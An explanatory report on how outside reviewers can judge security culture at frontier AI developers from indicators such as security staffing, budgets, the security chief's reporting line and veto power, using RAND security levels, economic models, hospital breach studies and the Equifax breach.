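# Organizational Indicators of Security Culture at Frontier AI Developers

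## What is security culture, and what can an outside reviewer see of it?

Security culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization acts when security conflicts with speed, cost or convenience. At a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, this conflict matters most for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Government offices, auditors and insurers sometimes have to judge from outside how well a developer protects its weights. They can seldom inspect the protections directly, so they look at organizational indicators, such as how many people work on security, whom the security chief reports to, whether the developer pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and what happens to employees who complain.

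### Model weights and who wants them

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and needs to know its architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights.

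A state that steals a model's weights could erase years of a rival's technological advantage, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. Criminals have a different reason to steal them. Many of the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are in the weights, and a thief can remove them and run the model unmonitored. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the parties interested in stealing weights as ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen the weaker attackers.

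A model's weights form a single digital object, often terabytes in size, so a developer can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers. Research know-how is harder to protect because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

### The RAND security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

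| Level | Attacker held off | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; skilled hackers who spray attacks at everyone |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Individual professionals; capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations of a kind they can run over 100 times a year |
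| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most |

The levels describe systems, so one company can hold different models at different levels. They cover insider threats only from SL3 up, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely" thwart most of its attackers, but says more cautiously that one could "plausibly" claim the same of an SL5 system. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for reaching that level.

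### What the word "culture" adds

Most of RAND's measures are technical, and a company can buy them. Nuclear operators learned some time ago that such measures are not enough. The 1986 Chernobyl accident turned the industry's attention to how people behave around dangerous equipment, first for safety and later for security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a guide on the subject, *Nuclear Security Culture*, in 2008. Since 2016, the amended treaty on protecting nuclear material has bound its parties to a set of principles that includes security culture.

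The IAEA took its theory from the organizational scholar Edgar Schein. He defined a group's culture as the basic assumptions that the group learned while solving its problems, that worked well enough to seem valid, and that it therefore teaches to newcomers. In his account, culture has three layers. The deepest is underlying assumptions, which people often hold unconsciously and never discuss. Above these are espoused values, the principles that leaders say they believe in. The surface layer is artefacts, which are documents, equipment, routines and visible behaviour. An outsider sees only the artefacts and has to infer the assumptions from them, as the IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017) acknowledges. One of its worked examples involves a possible tradition of letting senior staff and important visitors skip tiresome checks. The espoused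 value at such a site is that security matters, but junior staff who see these people skip the checks learn that it doesn't.

The IAEA officially defines security culture as the "characteristics, attitudes and behaviours" of individuals, organizations and institutions that support, enhance and sustain nuclear security. Taken strictly, this definition means a security culture cannot be bad, though the agency's own guide refers to defective ones. Schein's neutral definition is more useful for judging companies because it implies that every developer has a security culture, even one whose staff regard the security team as an obstacle.

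The IAEA asserts in its guide that most security lapses come from human failings and that a defective organizational culture lies behind most of those failings, but it gives no figures for either claim. An invented case shows how such a culture can let thieves in.

### One policy, two companies

An engineer has to find a fault in a model before a launch on Friday. Her debugging software must read the full weights, as RAND says many popular tools must, so she asks for broad access. Two companies have the same written policy for such requests. People get only the access their work requires, and two administrators must approve any security-critical step. Both principles come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an industry body's statement of basic security practice.

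At the first company, one of the approvers calls her and asks what she is trying to find out. She can run most of her tests through an interface that never exposes the weights, so the approvers grant her access to that, with an expiry date. The fix has to wait until Monday, and her manager grumbles but moves the launch.

At the second company, both approvers know the launch date and remember what happened to the last colleague who delayed a launch. They approve the request in four minutes without reading it, and nobody withdraws the access afterwards. By the end of the year, sixty people have the same access. All sixty are honest, but an attacker who takes over any one of their accounts can reach the weights.

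An auditor who checks the approval logs will find two signatures at each company. The second may look better run in the logs because it handles requests faster. The IAEA lists "compliance" among the attitudes that assessors find in staff, meaning that people follow rules whether or not doing so makes anything safer. This attitude is common at the second company.

Four things in this story are easy to confuse. The two-signature rule is a control, a specific protective measure. Culture is what the approvers do with the rule when a launch is at stake. An indicator is something a reviewer can observe and takes as evidence of what they cannot, such as the share of access requests that approvers turn down, or the later career of the colleague who delayed a launch. The outcome is whether anybody stole the weights.

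Reviewers go wrong when they confuse a company's security culture, controls, incident record and cultural indicators with one another. The IAEA warns that a company with excellent controls can remain exposed if it underestimates the people who operate them. A company can also have a clean record because no serious attacker has tried yet, and the agency lists an absence of crises among the causes of complacency. Indicators cannot reveal underlying attitudes. Some features are both controls and indicators. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws, helps find flaws and may also show how the company responds to bad news.

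### Why reviewers fall back on indicators

It would be better to examine the controls directly, but a well-run developer keeps them secret. RAND's benchmark for SL4 has the company treat details of its weight protection as sensitive and keep staff from discussing them outside secure places, so marking a developer down for this secrecy would penalize good practice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many such details are legitimately confidential and propose letting independent auditors see them under strict terms, though everyone else would still depend on a summary.

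Testing is expensive too. For RAND, a serious test at SL3 involves an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials so that it can act as an insider. Even with a full inventory of controls, reviewers could disagree about whether those controls were sufficient. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

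Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company alters its models and the software around them. They class governance and safety culture among the slower-moving elements, which periodic deep assessment can track. This slower pace is probably the best argument for looking at the organization. If a reviewer learns in March that engineers routinely overrule the security team, that is likely to still be true in June, whereas a configuration he checked in March may be gone by April. Reviewers can only presume this stability, because a new chief executive or a frightening competitor could change a company's priorities much faster.

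An outside reviewer mostly can't judge a developer's security culture by its record of breaches, because breaches can go undetected or undisclosed. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company may never know, as SecurityWeek observed in its coverage of RAND's work. RAND states that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, but this claim deserves some caution because the study it cites is about the lifespan of undisclosed software flaws, a related but slightly different question. RAND also reports that many of the national security experts it spoke to said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

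An outside reviewer can learn little from the public record. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Those leaks became known because copies appeared in public, but a spy service would keep its copy secret.

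### Four groups of indicators

Reviewers look at four groups of signs. The first is resources, the people and money that a developer devotes to security. The second is authority, which covers the chain of managers above the chief information security officer (CISO) and the CISO's power to block or delay a launch, a training run or a grant of access. The third is openness to outsiders, which includes bug bounties, independent audits and the disclosure of incidents. The fourth is how the developer treats staff, especially those who raise concerns.

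RAND's benchmarks already include a sign from each group: the size and experience of the security team, its veto power, a bug bounty, and a channel for employees to report risks to leadership. RAND chose its measures by consulting experts and drawing on about thirty interviews and existing guidance. It did not test whether companies with these features suffer fewer thefts, and it could hardly have done so, because so few thefts come to light.

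How much a reviewer learns from each group depends on who the reviewer is.

| Group | The public can see | A regulator with document powers can also see | Only insiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Job advertisements, staff profiles, company statements | Budgets, payroll, unfilled posts | How much of the team's time goes to protecting weights |
| Authority | The CISO's name, sometimes the CISO's superior, published policies | Organization charts, board minutes, written objections and who overruled them | Objections that nobody bothered to raise |
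| Openness to outsiders | Bounty terms, published audit summaries, announced incidents | Full audit reports, rejected bounty claims, unannounced incidents | Whether engineers welcome outside reports or resent them |
| Treatment of staff | Lawsuits, press accounts, published whistleblowing policies | Exit agreements, complaint files, records of dismissals | Whether people are afraid to speak |

Resources seem the easiest group of indicators to measure, at least for a regulator, who can get exact figures. The public has to guess from job advertisements, which show that a company wants to hire security engineers but not whether it already employs any. Even an exact headcount doesn't show how many of the staff protect model weights rather than do routine IT support, such as resetting passwords.

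RAND asks that the security team hold a veto "formally and in practice". By requesting documents, a reviewer can confirm that the veto exists formally much more easily than that it works in practice. If a CISO has lost several arguments and stopped objecting, the minutes of later meetings will show no disagreement, which a reviewer could mistake for agreement.

The public can see more of the openness indicators than of any other group of indicators, because openness is partly meant to be visible. Developers also have the most control over what the public sees in this group. A company sets the terms of its bug bounty and decides which audits to summarize.

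Evidence about how a company treats its staff is different because much of it becomes public against the company's wishes, through lawsuits and the press. This makes it harder to stage but also incomplete, since outsiders see a dispute only when someone is willing to pursue it openly. A company where nobody dares to do so will look peaceful. Treatment of staff bears directly on insider theft. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of exfiltrating data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. Such observations can help prevent theft only if the people who make them feel able to report them.

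Interviews can give an outsider some insight into the last column of the table, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to them as well as to governance records. But the IAEA, writing about self-assessment at nuclear sites, considers voluntary participation vital to frank answers and wants those answers kept confidential. If a regulator compels testimony, participation is no longer voluntary, and the regulator may not be able to promise confidentiality.

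## Do larger security teams and budgets mean better security?

A regulator can get exact figures for a developer's security staff and budget, but it is less clear whether higher figures predict better security. Economic theory gives some reason to expect spending to help. Studies comparing spending with breaches have found conflicting results, partly because companies that expect attacks spend more.

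### How much a company should spend

Much of the economic work on this question builds on *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which models how much a company should spend to protect one body of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The model has three inputs. The loss λ is what a breach would cost the company. The threat t is the probability that someone attacks. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company buys no further protection. The expected loss before any new spending is v × L, where L = t × λ.

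The company then spends an amount z, which lowers the probability of a successful attack from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers it, that each dollar achieves less than the one before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The company's net benefit is the loss it avoids minus what it spends:

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

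Suppose a developer would lose $200 million if a thief copied one of its models, and the chance of a serious attempt is 50%, so L is $100 million. With a vulnerability of 0.4, the expected loss is $40 million. Suppose also that spending z million dollars divides the vulnerability by 1 + z/10. The first $10 million halves the vulnerability to 0.2 and cuts the expected loss by $20 million. An eleventh million would cut it by only about $950,000, so the developer should stop at $10 million, a quarter of the original expected loss.

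Gordon and Loeb worked through two families of breach functions, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β express how productive the spending is. For both families they proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent:

z* ≤ vL/e

The example above belongs to the first family, with β equal to 1. In that family, the best amount to spend is at most (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1) of the expected loss. This limit is 25 percent when β is 1 and approaches 37 percent as β grows. Gordon and Loeb note that the best amount is well below 37 percent in most cases.

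A follow-up article, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the limit to many other functions, while Willemson and Hausken found functions for which it fails. The limit could fail for protection that works only when complete. If isolating a developer's weights from the internet costs $30 million, doing half the job achieves nothing, and doing all of it removes an expected loss of $40 million, then spending the $30 million is worthwhile even though it is 75 percent of the loss.

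The 37 percent figure is a ceiling, although it is sometimes treated as a budgeting rule. A company can spend far less than the ceiling and still be spending the best amount, so the figure is no use to a reviewer who suspects that a developer spends too little. The ceiling also depends on guesswork. If a theft would cost a developer $10 billion, the ceiling is about $184 million when the chance of theft this year is 5 percent, and about $37 million when it is 1 percent. Nobody can confidently tell those two probabilities apart for a kind of theft with almost no public record.

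A small budget is also ambiguous in this model. The system may already be secure, it may be cheap to fix, or its owner may have given up on protecting it. Gordon and Loeb show that under some assumptions the best level of spending first rises with vulnerability and then falls, because extremely exposed information can cost too much to protect. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an invented appliance maker with databases worth $100 million each. A database with a 60 percent chance of a breach gets $4 million of protection, but one with an 80 percent chance gets only $3 million, because the article assumes that the first few million dollars fix most of its weaknesses.

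### The public's stake in the budget

In Gordon and Loeb's economic model, a company counts only its own losses. When someone steals a frontier model's weights, other people lose too, including anyone harmed by a criminal who has removed the model's safeguards. *Investing in Cybersecurity* calls these losses externalities and adds them to the company's private loss to get the social cost of a breach. A developer has little financial reason to count externalities unless a law or contract makes it pay for them.

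The gap can be large. In the earlier example, the developer should spend $10 million. If a theft costs outsiders three times as much as it costs the company, including their losses raises L from $100 million to $400 million. With the same breach function, the best spending for society is $30 million, which would cut the vulnerability to 0.1. Spending $10 million is still right for the developer's shareholders, but it leaves an attack twice as likely to succeed as the public would want.

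This gap is probably wider for the theft of weights than for most thefts, because the developer keeps its own copy and can go on selling access to the model. If the thief is a spy service that never competes for customers, the developer may lose little money while its country loses a technological lead. Much of the burden of security for an AI developer is also slower work, which a security budget doesn't record, and a company racing its competitors may mind the delay more than the expense.

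Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or potentially catastrophic losses, because it assumes a risk-neutral company, one that considers only average outcomes. It also holds the threat fixed, so spending changes the chance that an attack succeeds but not the chance that someone attempts one. Both assumptions fit frontier AI models badly. A better AI model attracts more capable thieves, so a developer whose security budget stays the same can become less secure each time it improves its product.

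### What researchers found in hospitals

Hospitals are among the few organizations whose security measures researchers can compare with results. Since 2009, US law has required hospitals to report large breaches of patient records, so researchers have a public list of these breaches.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared investments that healthcare organizations made before a security failure with those they made in response to one. The study used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how each kind of investment was related to the risk of a security failure over time. Proactive investment was associated with a lower failure rate than reactive investment and was more cost-effective. The benefit was greater when organizations invested voluntarily, and outside pressure weakened it.

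This is some of the better evidence that spending matters, though it doesn't prove that the spending itself improved security. An organization that buys protection before anything has gone wrong probably has careful managers, who would also patch their software and train their staff. This is a bigger problem for a researcher studying causes than for a reviewer, because if early spending reveals careful managers, it is a useful sign whether or not the money itself stopped any attackers. It would stop being useful if developers began hiring to impress reviewers, and the finding about outside pressure suggests that they might.

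*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) gives more reason for doubt. The study used data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, or about two breaches a year for every hundred hospitals. Contrary to its hypothesis, having more security technology did not directly reduce breaches.

The researchers explain this as symbolic adoption, which means taking on a security measure for appearance without changing how people work. Substantive adoption means building the measure into daily routines. The second company in the earlier example has adopted its two-signature rule symbolically, because its approvers sign without reading. Angst and colleagues found that symbolic adoption made security investments less effective and breaches more likely. Hospitals that integrated security more deeply into their processes had fewer breaches, but the benefit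 took time to appear.

The researchers inferred that some hospitals were symbolic adopters; they did not observe this directly. They used a statistical technique that groups organizations by how their risk develops over the years, and interpreted one of the two resulting groups as symbolic adopters. Hospitals in that group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, faith-based, non-teaching and less adventurous with information technology. I would not apply this list to AI developers, which are nearly all young, commercial and very adventurous with technology. The more general finding, that the same purchase can protect one organization and do little for another, applies more readily because nothing about it is specific to hospitals.

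In *Estimating the Contextual Risk of Data Breach*, Sen and Borle (2015) studied breach risk using theories from criminology. One of these implies that better-guarded targets should suffer fewer crimes, but they found that more investment in IT security went with a higher risk of breaches, both within US states and within industries. They suggest that organizations may be spending on the wrong controls. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the link partly reflects organizations investing more because their risk is higher.

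### Why heavy spenders can report more breaches

*SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviews research on cyber losses and what prevents them. It shows how simple comparisons produce spurious results, such as companies seeming to suffer more compromises when they spend more on security or install more software updates. To avoid this, Woods and Böhme propose a causal model that separates an organization's security from the threat it faces and from its exposure, meaning how much it has that an attacker could reach. Researchers cannot observe any of these directly, so they have to estimate each from indicators, and spending is only one indicator of security.

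The misleading link between higher security spending and more breaches arises partly because likely targets spend more on security. A bank spends more than a bakery because more thieves want to rob it, and it may still suffer more break-ins. Another reason is that a company with good investigators will find intrusions that a careless company misses. Breaches also increase spending, because a company that has just lost data usually hires more security staff.

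The effect can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Company A spends little and faces 10 serious attacks a year. One in five succeeds, and the company notices a quarter of the resulting two breaches, so on average it records one breach every two years. Company B spends heavily because it faces 40 serious attacks a year. One in ten succeeds, and the company notices three quarters of the resulting four breaches, so it records three a year. Company B records six times as many breaches as Company A, even though each attack on it is half as likely to succeed.

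Woods and Böhme find that when researchers account for threat and exposure, indicators of security do help to explain which organizations suffer compromises, especially in studies that combine several indicators. This is encouraging for reviewers who use such indicators, but it offers little support for using headcount or budget alone. It also suggests comparing a developer with others that face similar attackers. A frontier developer that spends ten times as much as an ordinary software company may still be underprotected against the attackers who want its weights.

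### What AI developers disclose

Anthropic has published the clearest staffing figure. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, included a security standard called ASL-3, which Anthropic expected would require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports a share of 5.2 percent and describes the commitment as fulfilled.

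Anthropic's figure of 5.2 percent is only just inside the range, and that depends on counting "security-adjacent" roles, which the company did not define in its report. The report's text gives the figure for "security and security-adjacent roles", but its summary table leaves out the adjacent roles and reads "Security is staffed at 5.2% of total employees". A reader who sees only the table would probably think the security team is larger than it is.

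The 5 to 10 percent range was also an estimate for a limited set of attackers. The ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted state operations. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, as well as employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at the range, which can't be used to estimate how many people it would take to defend against a determined intelligence agency.

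Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, does not specify what share of staff should work on security. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The company now promises to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 measures, and makes a designated officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". It also plans to fund ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It considers specific lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future levels of AI capability.

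This change has some merit, since a fixed percentage gives companies a reason to relabel people to reach it. But outsiders no longer have a figure to follow from year to year, so they can't tell from the policy whether Anthropic's share has risen or fallen since May 2025.

According to one unnamed person cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure in August 2026. This is the best-known figure for OpenAI, but it does not show how many engineers moved, how long they will stay, or how much they knew about security beforehand. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in security, which outsiders cannot check.

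If the report is right, this was a large commitment by a company in a hurry, and it took those engineers away from other work. It is less clear whether Kwon and Johnson would call it proactive. The commitment came two months before OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, but years after staff first warned about weak security. If Angst and colleagues are right that integration takes time, a reviewer should not expect the full benefit by December.

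Developers have also been hiring people who understand espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" posts, which involve monitoring its employees. In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security.

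Unlike a staffing share, such hires show which attackers a company is worried about. A developer that expected only ordinary criminals would have little use for a counterintelligence specialist. Advisers and directors are weaker evidence. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Such people may ask good questions, but they don't run access controls, and appointing someone well known is among the easiest things a company can do for the sake of appearance.

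The recording device shows how hard it is to judge these hires by results. Fourteen months after Mahairas arrived, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting it. This could count as a failure to stop an insider, but OpenAI's spokesperson presented the company's recent actions as evidence that its security program works. A company without such a program might never have found the device, so it would have appeared more secure.

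There seems to be no comparable staffing figure for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For Meta, Constantin relays only that its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. A staffing share would be hard to interpret for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab anyway, because both belong to much larger companies whose central security teams also protect them.

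### One team, nine ratios

Even an honest and exact headcount can produce very different ratios. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees and a market value of $1 trillion. It spends $20 billion a year on compute (the computers that train and run its models). Sixty people protect its weights and research systems. The whole security department, which also looks after laptops, offices and customer data, has 160 people. Adding "security-adjacent" staff, such as compliance officers and the administrators who manage passwords, brings the total to 240.

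| Who counts | People | Share of employees | People per $1 billion of yearly compute | People per $100 billion of company value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who protect weights and research systems | 60 | 1.5% | 3 | 6 |
| The whole security department | 160 | 4% | 8 | 16 |
| The department and adjacent staff | 240 | 6% | 12 | 24 |

Only the broadest count would fall within Anthropic's old range of 5 to 10 percent. The trend can also depend on the denominator, so the developer and a critic could truthfully report opposite trends. Suppose that a year later the developer has 5,000 employees, the security department has grown to 250, and spending on compute has doubled to $40 billion. The department's share of employees has risen from 4 to 5 percent, while the number of security staff per billion dollars of compute has fallen from 8 to about 6.

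The size of a security team or its budget can be divided by the developer's number of employees, compute or value. The number of employees roughly tracks how many accounts an attacker could take over and how many insiders might steal. Compute tracks how much machinery the security team has to watch. Value tracks how much someone might want to steal.

Compute and value are also hard to measure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market listing, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. These are promises of future spending, so they can't be used in place of yearly spending. If the invented developer had made the same commitments, dividing its 160 security staff by that total would give 0.2 people per billion dollars instead of 8. Fortune (2026) reported that a funding round in May had valued Anthropic at close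 to $1 trillion, but that valuation covers customers, staff and hopes for future models as well as its current weights.

None of these ratios should stay constant as a developer grows. A set of weights that becomes ten times as valuable doesn't need ten times as many guards if the developer still keeps it in the same few places. Absolute numbers matter more when a team is small. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before allowing for holidays. A developer with three security staff cannot do this with its own people, whatever share of the workforce they are. A reviewer can therefore learn more from finding a tiny team than from finding a large one.

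Headcounts also leave out a growing part of security work. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights must get approval from a second person. Giving that approval is security work, whatever the approver's job title. Outside testers attack the company's systems, and partners that host its models must run equivalent controls with their own staff. In 2025 Anthropic was also using its own model, Claude, to help review routine code changes. It now plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders. If that works, a developer could monitor far more activity without hiring anyone or changing the share of its staff who work in security.

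## Does it matter whom the security chief reports to, and whether they can say no?

Even a large security team can protect a developer's model weights only if someone powerful backs its objections. The chief information security officer (CISO) usually takes those objections to senior management. Their effect depends on whom the CISO reports to and whether the CISO can stop work without that person's agreement.

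### The usual reporting lines

The CISO's job grew out of the IT department. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) describes the typical stages. A company starts with a few security specialists in IT operations, then forms a security group under an IT manager, then appoints a CISO under the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's IT. In the last stage, the CISO becomes the CIO's equal.

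Most companies have not reached that last stage. Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (2026) summarizes a survey by IANS and the recruiter Artico Search in which 64 percent of CISOs reported into IT, usually to the CIO or the chief technology officer. *No. 12* of the newsletter Material Incidents, which used US companies' annual filings, found that nearly 40 percent reported to a CIO and another 31 percent to the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the chief technology officer.

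Each line has its own weakness.

| The CISO's superior | What the CISO gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Head of IT | Daily contact with the people who run the systems | The superior's success depends on speed, cost and uptime, and the CISO's findings are criticisms of the superior's work |
| Chief executive | Nobody in between can bury a warning | The chief executive has little time, and may want the launch more than anyone |
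| General counsel | Independence from IT, and a superior who knows the company's legal duties | The CISO is far from the engineers, and lawyers may prefer to keep weaknesses out of writing |
| Chief risk officer | Security competes with other risks on equal terms | The company may have no serious risk program for the CISO to join |
| Board | A way around every executive | Directors meet a few times a year and cannot supervise daily work |

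TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level* recommends having the security chief report to a risk officer only at companies with a mature risk program, such as banks and defense contractors. Security chiefs who report to the board usually do so through a second, "dotted" line alongside their ordinary one. According to IANS and Artico, dotted lines often matter as much as direct ones, or more.

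At a frontier developer, the CISO's main conflict is probably with the people who want wider access to the weights and faster launches, rather than with IT. These are mostly researchers and product managers, and the executive who represents them may well be the chief executive. Having the CISO report to the chief executive instead of the CIO removes the conflict with IT but leaves this one in place.

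A security chief may also report to the chief executive because the post is new or because the company has had a breach. Karanja (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, studied companies that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014 and found that CISOs in newly created posts tended to report to the chief executive, while replacements tended to report to the CIO. Steve Martano of Artico told Hunt Scanlon that some CISOs report to the chief executive only temporarily, for instance after a breach. AI developers are young and their security posts are mostly new, so a reviewer should expect short reporting lines there and shouldn't treat them as strong evidence of a good security culture.

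Titles are even weaker evidence. The share of large listed companies whose CISO holds an executive title rose from 34 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2025, but small companies sometimes give inflated titles to make up for lower pay. Knowing whom the CISO actually meets is more useful. In the IANS and Artico survey, 91 percent of CISOs dealt one-on-one with the CIO or chief technology officer at least monthly, but they tended to see the chief executive quarterly or when something came up.

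### Equifax and the missed patch

The common advice is to move security out of IT. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had done so years before attackers stole data on about 148 million people from it in 2017. According to the US House Oversight Committee's report *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the security chief once reported to the head of IT, but the two disagreed so fundamentally that the company moved security into the legal department. The arrangement stayed in place after both had left. By 2017 the security chief, Susan Mauldin, reported to the chief legal officer, while the head of IT, David Webb, reported to the chief executive. Mauldin was not on the chief executive's senior leadership team.

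In March 2017 the US government warned companies about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building websites. A day later, Equifax's security staff emailed the warning to more than 400 people and told whoever was responsible for the software to patch it within 48 hours. Equifax was running Struts on an old website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. Nobody patched it there, and when the security staff scanned the network for the flaw, they missed it. Attackers came in through that website in May and stayed for 76 days.

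The security staff could find flaws and set deadlines, but the people who installed patches reported to a different executive. Neither group was clearly responsible for checking that the patch was installed. The committee concluded that unclear lines of authority had led to a gap between the company's policies and what its staff did. Equifax fired Graeme Payne, a senior IT executive, for failing to forward the email alert. Payne told the committee that a senior vice president could hardly forward every such alert to people three or four layers down.

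It's hard to say how much the reporting line contributed to the breach. Equifax also had no complete inventory of its software, and an expired certificate had kept the device meant to inspect the website's traffic from doing so for 19 months. Those failures could have happened under any reporting structure. If Mauldin had worked for Webb, she might have got the patch installed, or she might have learned not to raise such problems with him. After the breach, Equifax hired a new security chief, who reported to the chief executive.

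The Equifax case suggests a better test than the organization chart. A reviewer can pick one urgent fix from the past year and follow it from the first warning until the last machine was fixed. At an AI developer, this path probably runs from the security team to the engineers who operate the training clusters and have their own deadlines.

### Technology executives in top management

There seems to be no finished study of whether the CISO's reporting line affects breaches. Varghese and Bui (2026), in *From Oversight to Resilience*, have begun studying whether it affects how well companies respond to incidents, and they describe the existing evidence as limited. The nearest substitute is research on whether technology executives belong to top management.

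Kwon (2010), in *Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets*, used pay data on the five to nine top executives at each of 1,462 large US companies. At 283 companies, this group included a technology executive, such as a CIO or a security chief. Kwon searched news reports from 2003 to 2008 and found 232 breaches at companies of this kind. In a logistic regression, the odds of a breach were 31 percent lower for companies that had such an executive in the previous year (coefficient −0.37, standard error 0.215). However, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 55 percent lower odds to 5 percent higher, so the result could be chance.

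Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang published a later version of this work, *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches* (2013), which covered the same years and also found that companies with a technology executive in top management were less likely to suffer a breach.

The real benefit could be larger than 31 percent because, as with spending, reverse causation and better detection would tend to hide it. Companies may promote technology executives after a breach, and attentive executives find and announce more breaches. The benefit could also be zero, because companies that put technology executives in top management may also hire better engineers, and Kwon controlled only for company performance and the industry's use of IT in this estimate.

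The detection problem has less effect on a second result in Kwon's dissertation, because outside auditors have to look for weaknesses in a company's IT controls whether or not anyone has attacked it. Companies with a technology executive in top management had about 52 percent lower odds of such a weakness, and the statistical evidence for this result was stronger than for the one on breaches.

The measure of status is loose, though, because Kwon recorded who was among the best-paid executives, not who reported to whom, and put CIOs and security chiefs in one group. A company with a powerful CIO and a CISO who reports to that CIO would count as having technology in top management, even though it has the conflict of interest that people worry about when security reports to IT.

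Kwon also found more breaches where technology executives had been leaving more often. A reviewer can check turnover fairly easily by asking how long the last few security chiefs stayed and why they left.

Other studies have mixed results. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2021) examined breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found fewer at companies whose chief executive had IT expertise and at companies whose CIO belonged to top management. By contrast, ISTARI's *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches* summarizes research in which companies that publicly disclosed having a CIO were more likely to suffer a breach. Perhaps companies that disclose a CIO depend more on computers and have more to steal. In the same research, CIOs with a background in technology and longer experience in the post were associated with fewer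 breaches, which suggests that a reviewer should give more weight to a CIO's background and experience than to whether the company has a CIO.

### Board committees

*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies with a committee of directors overseeing technology were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one. Young committees accounted for most of the link, which weakened as committees became established.

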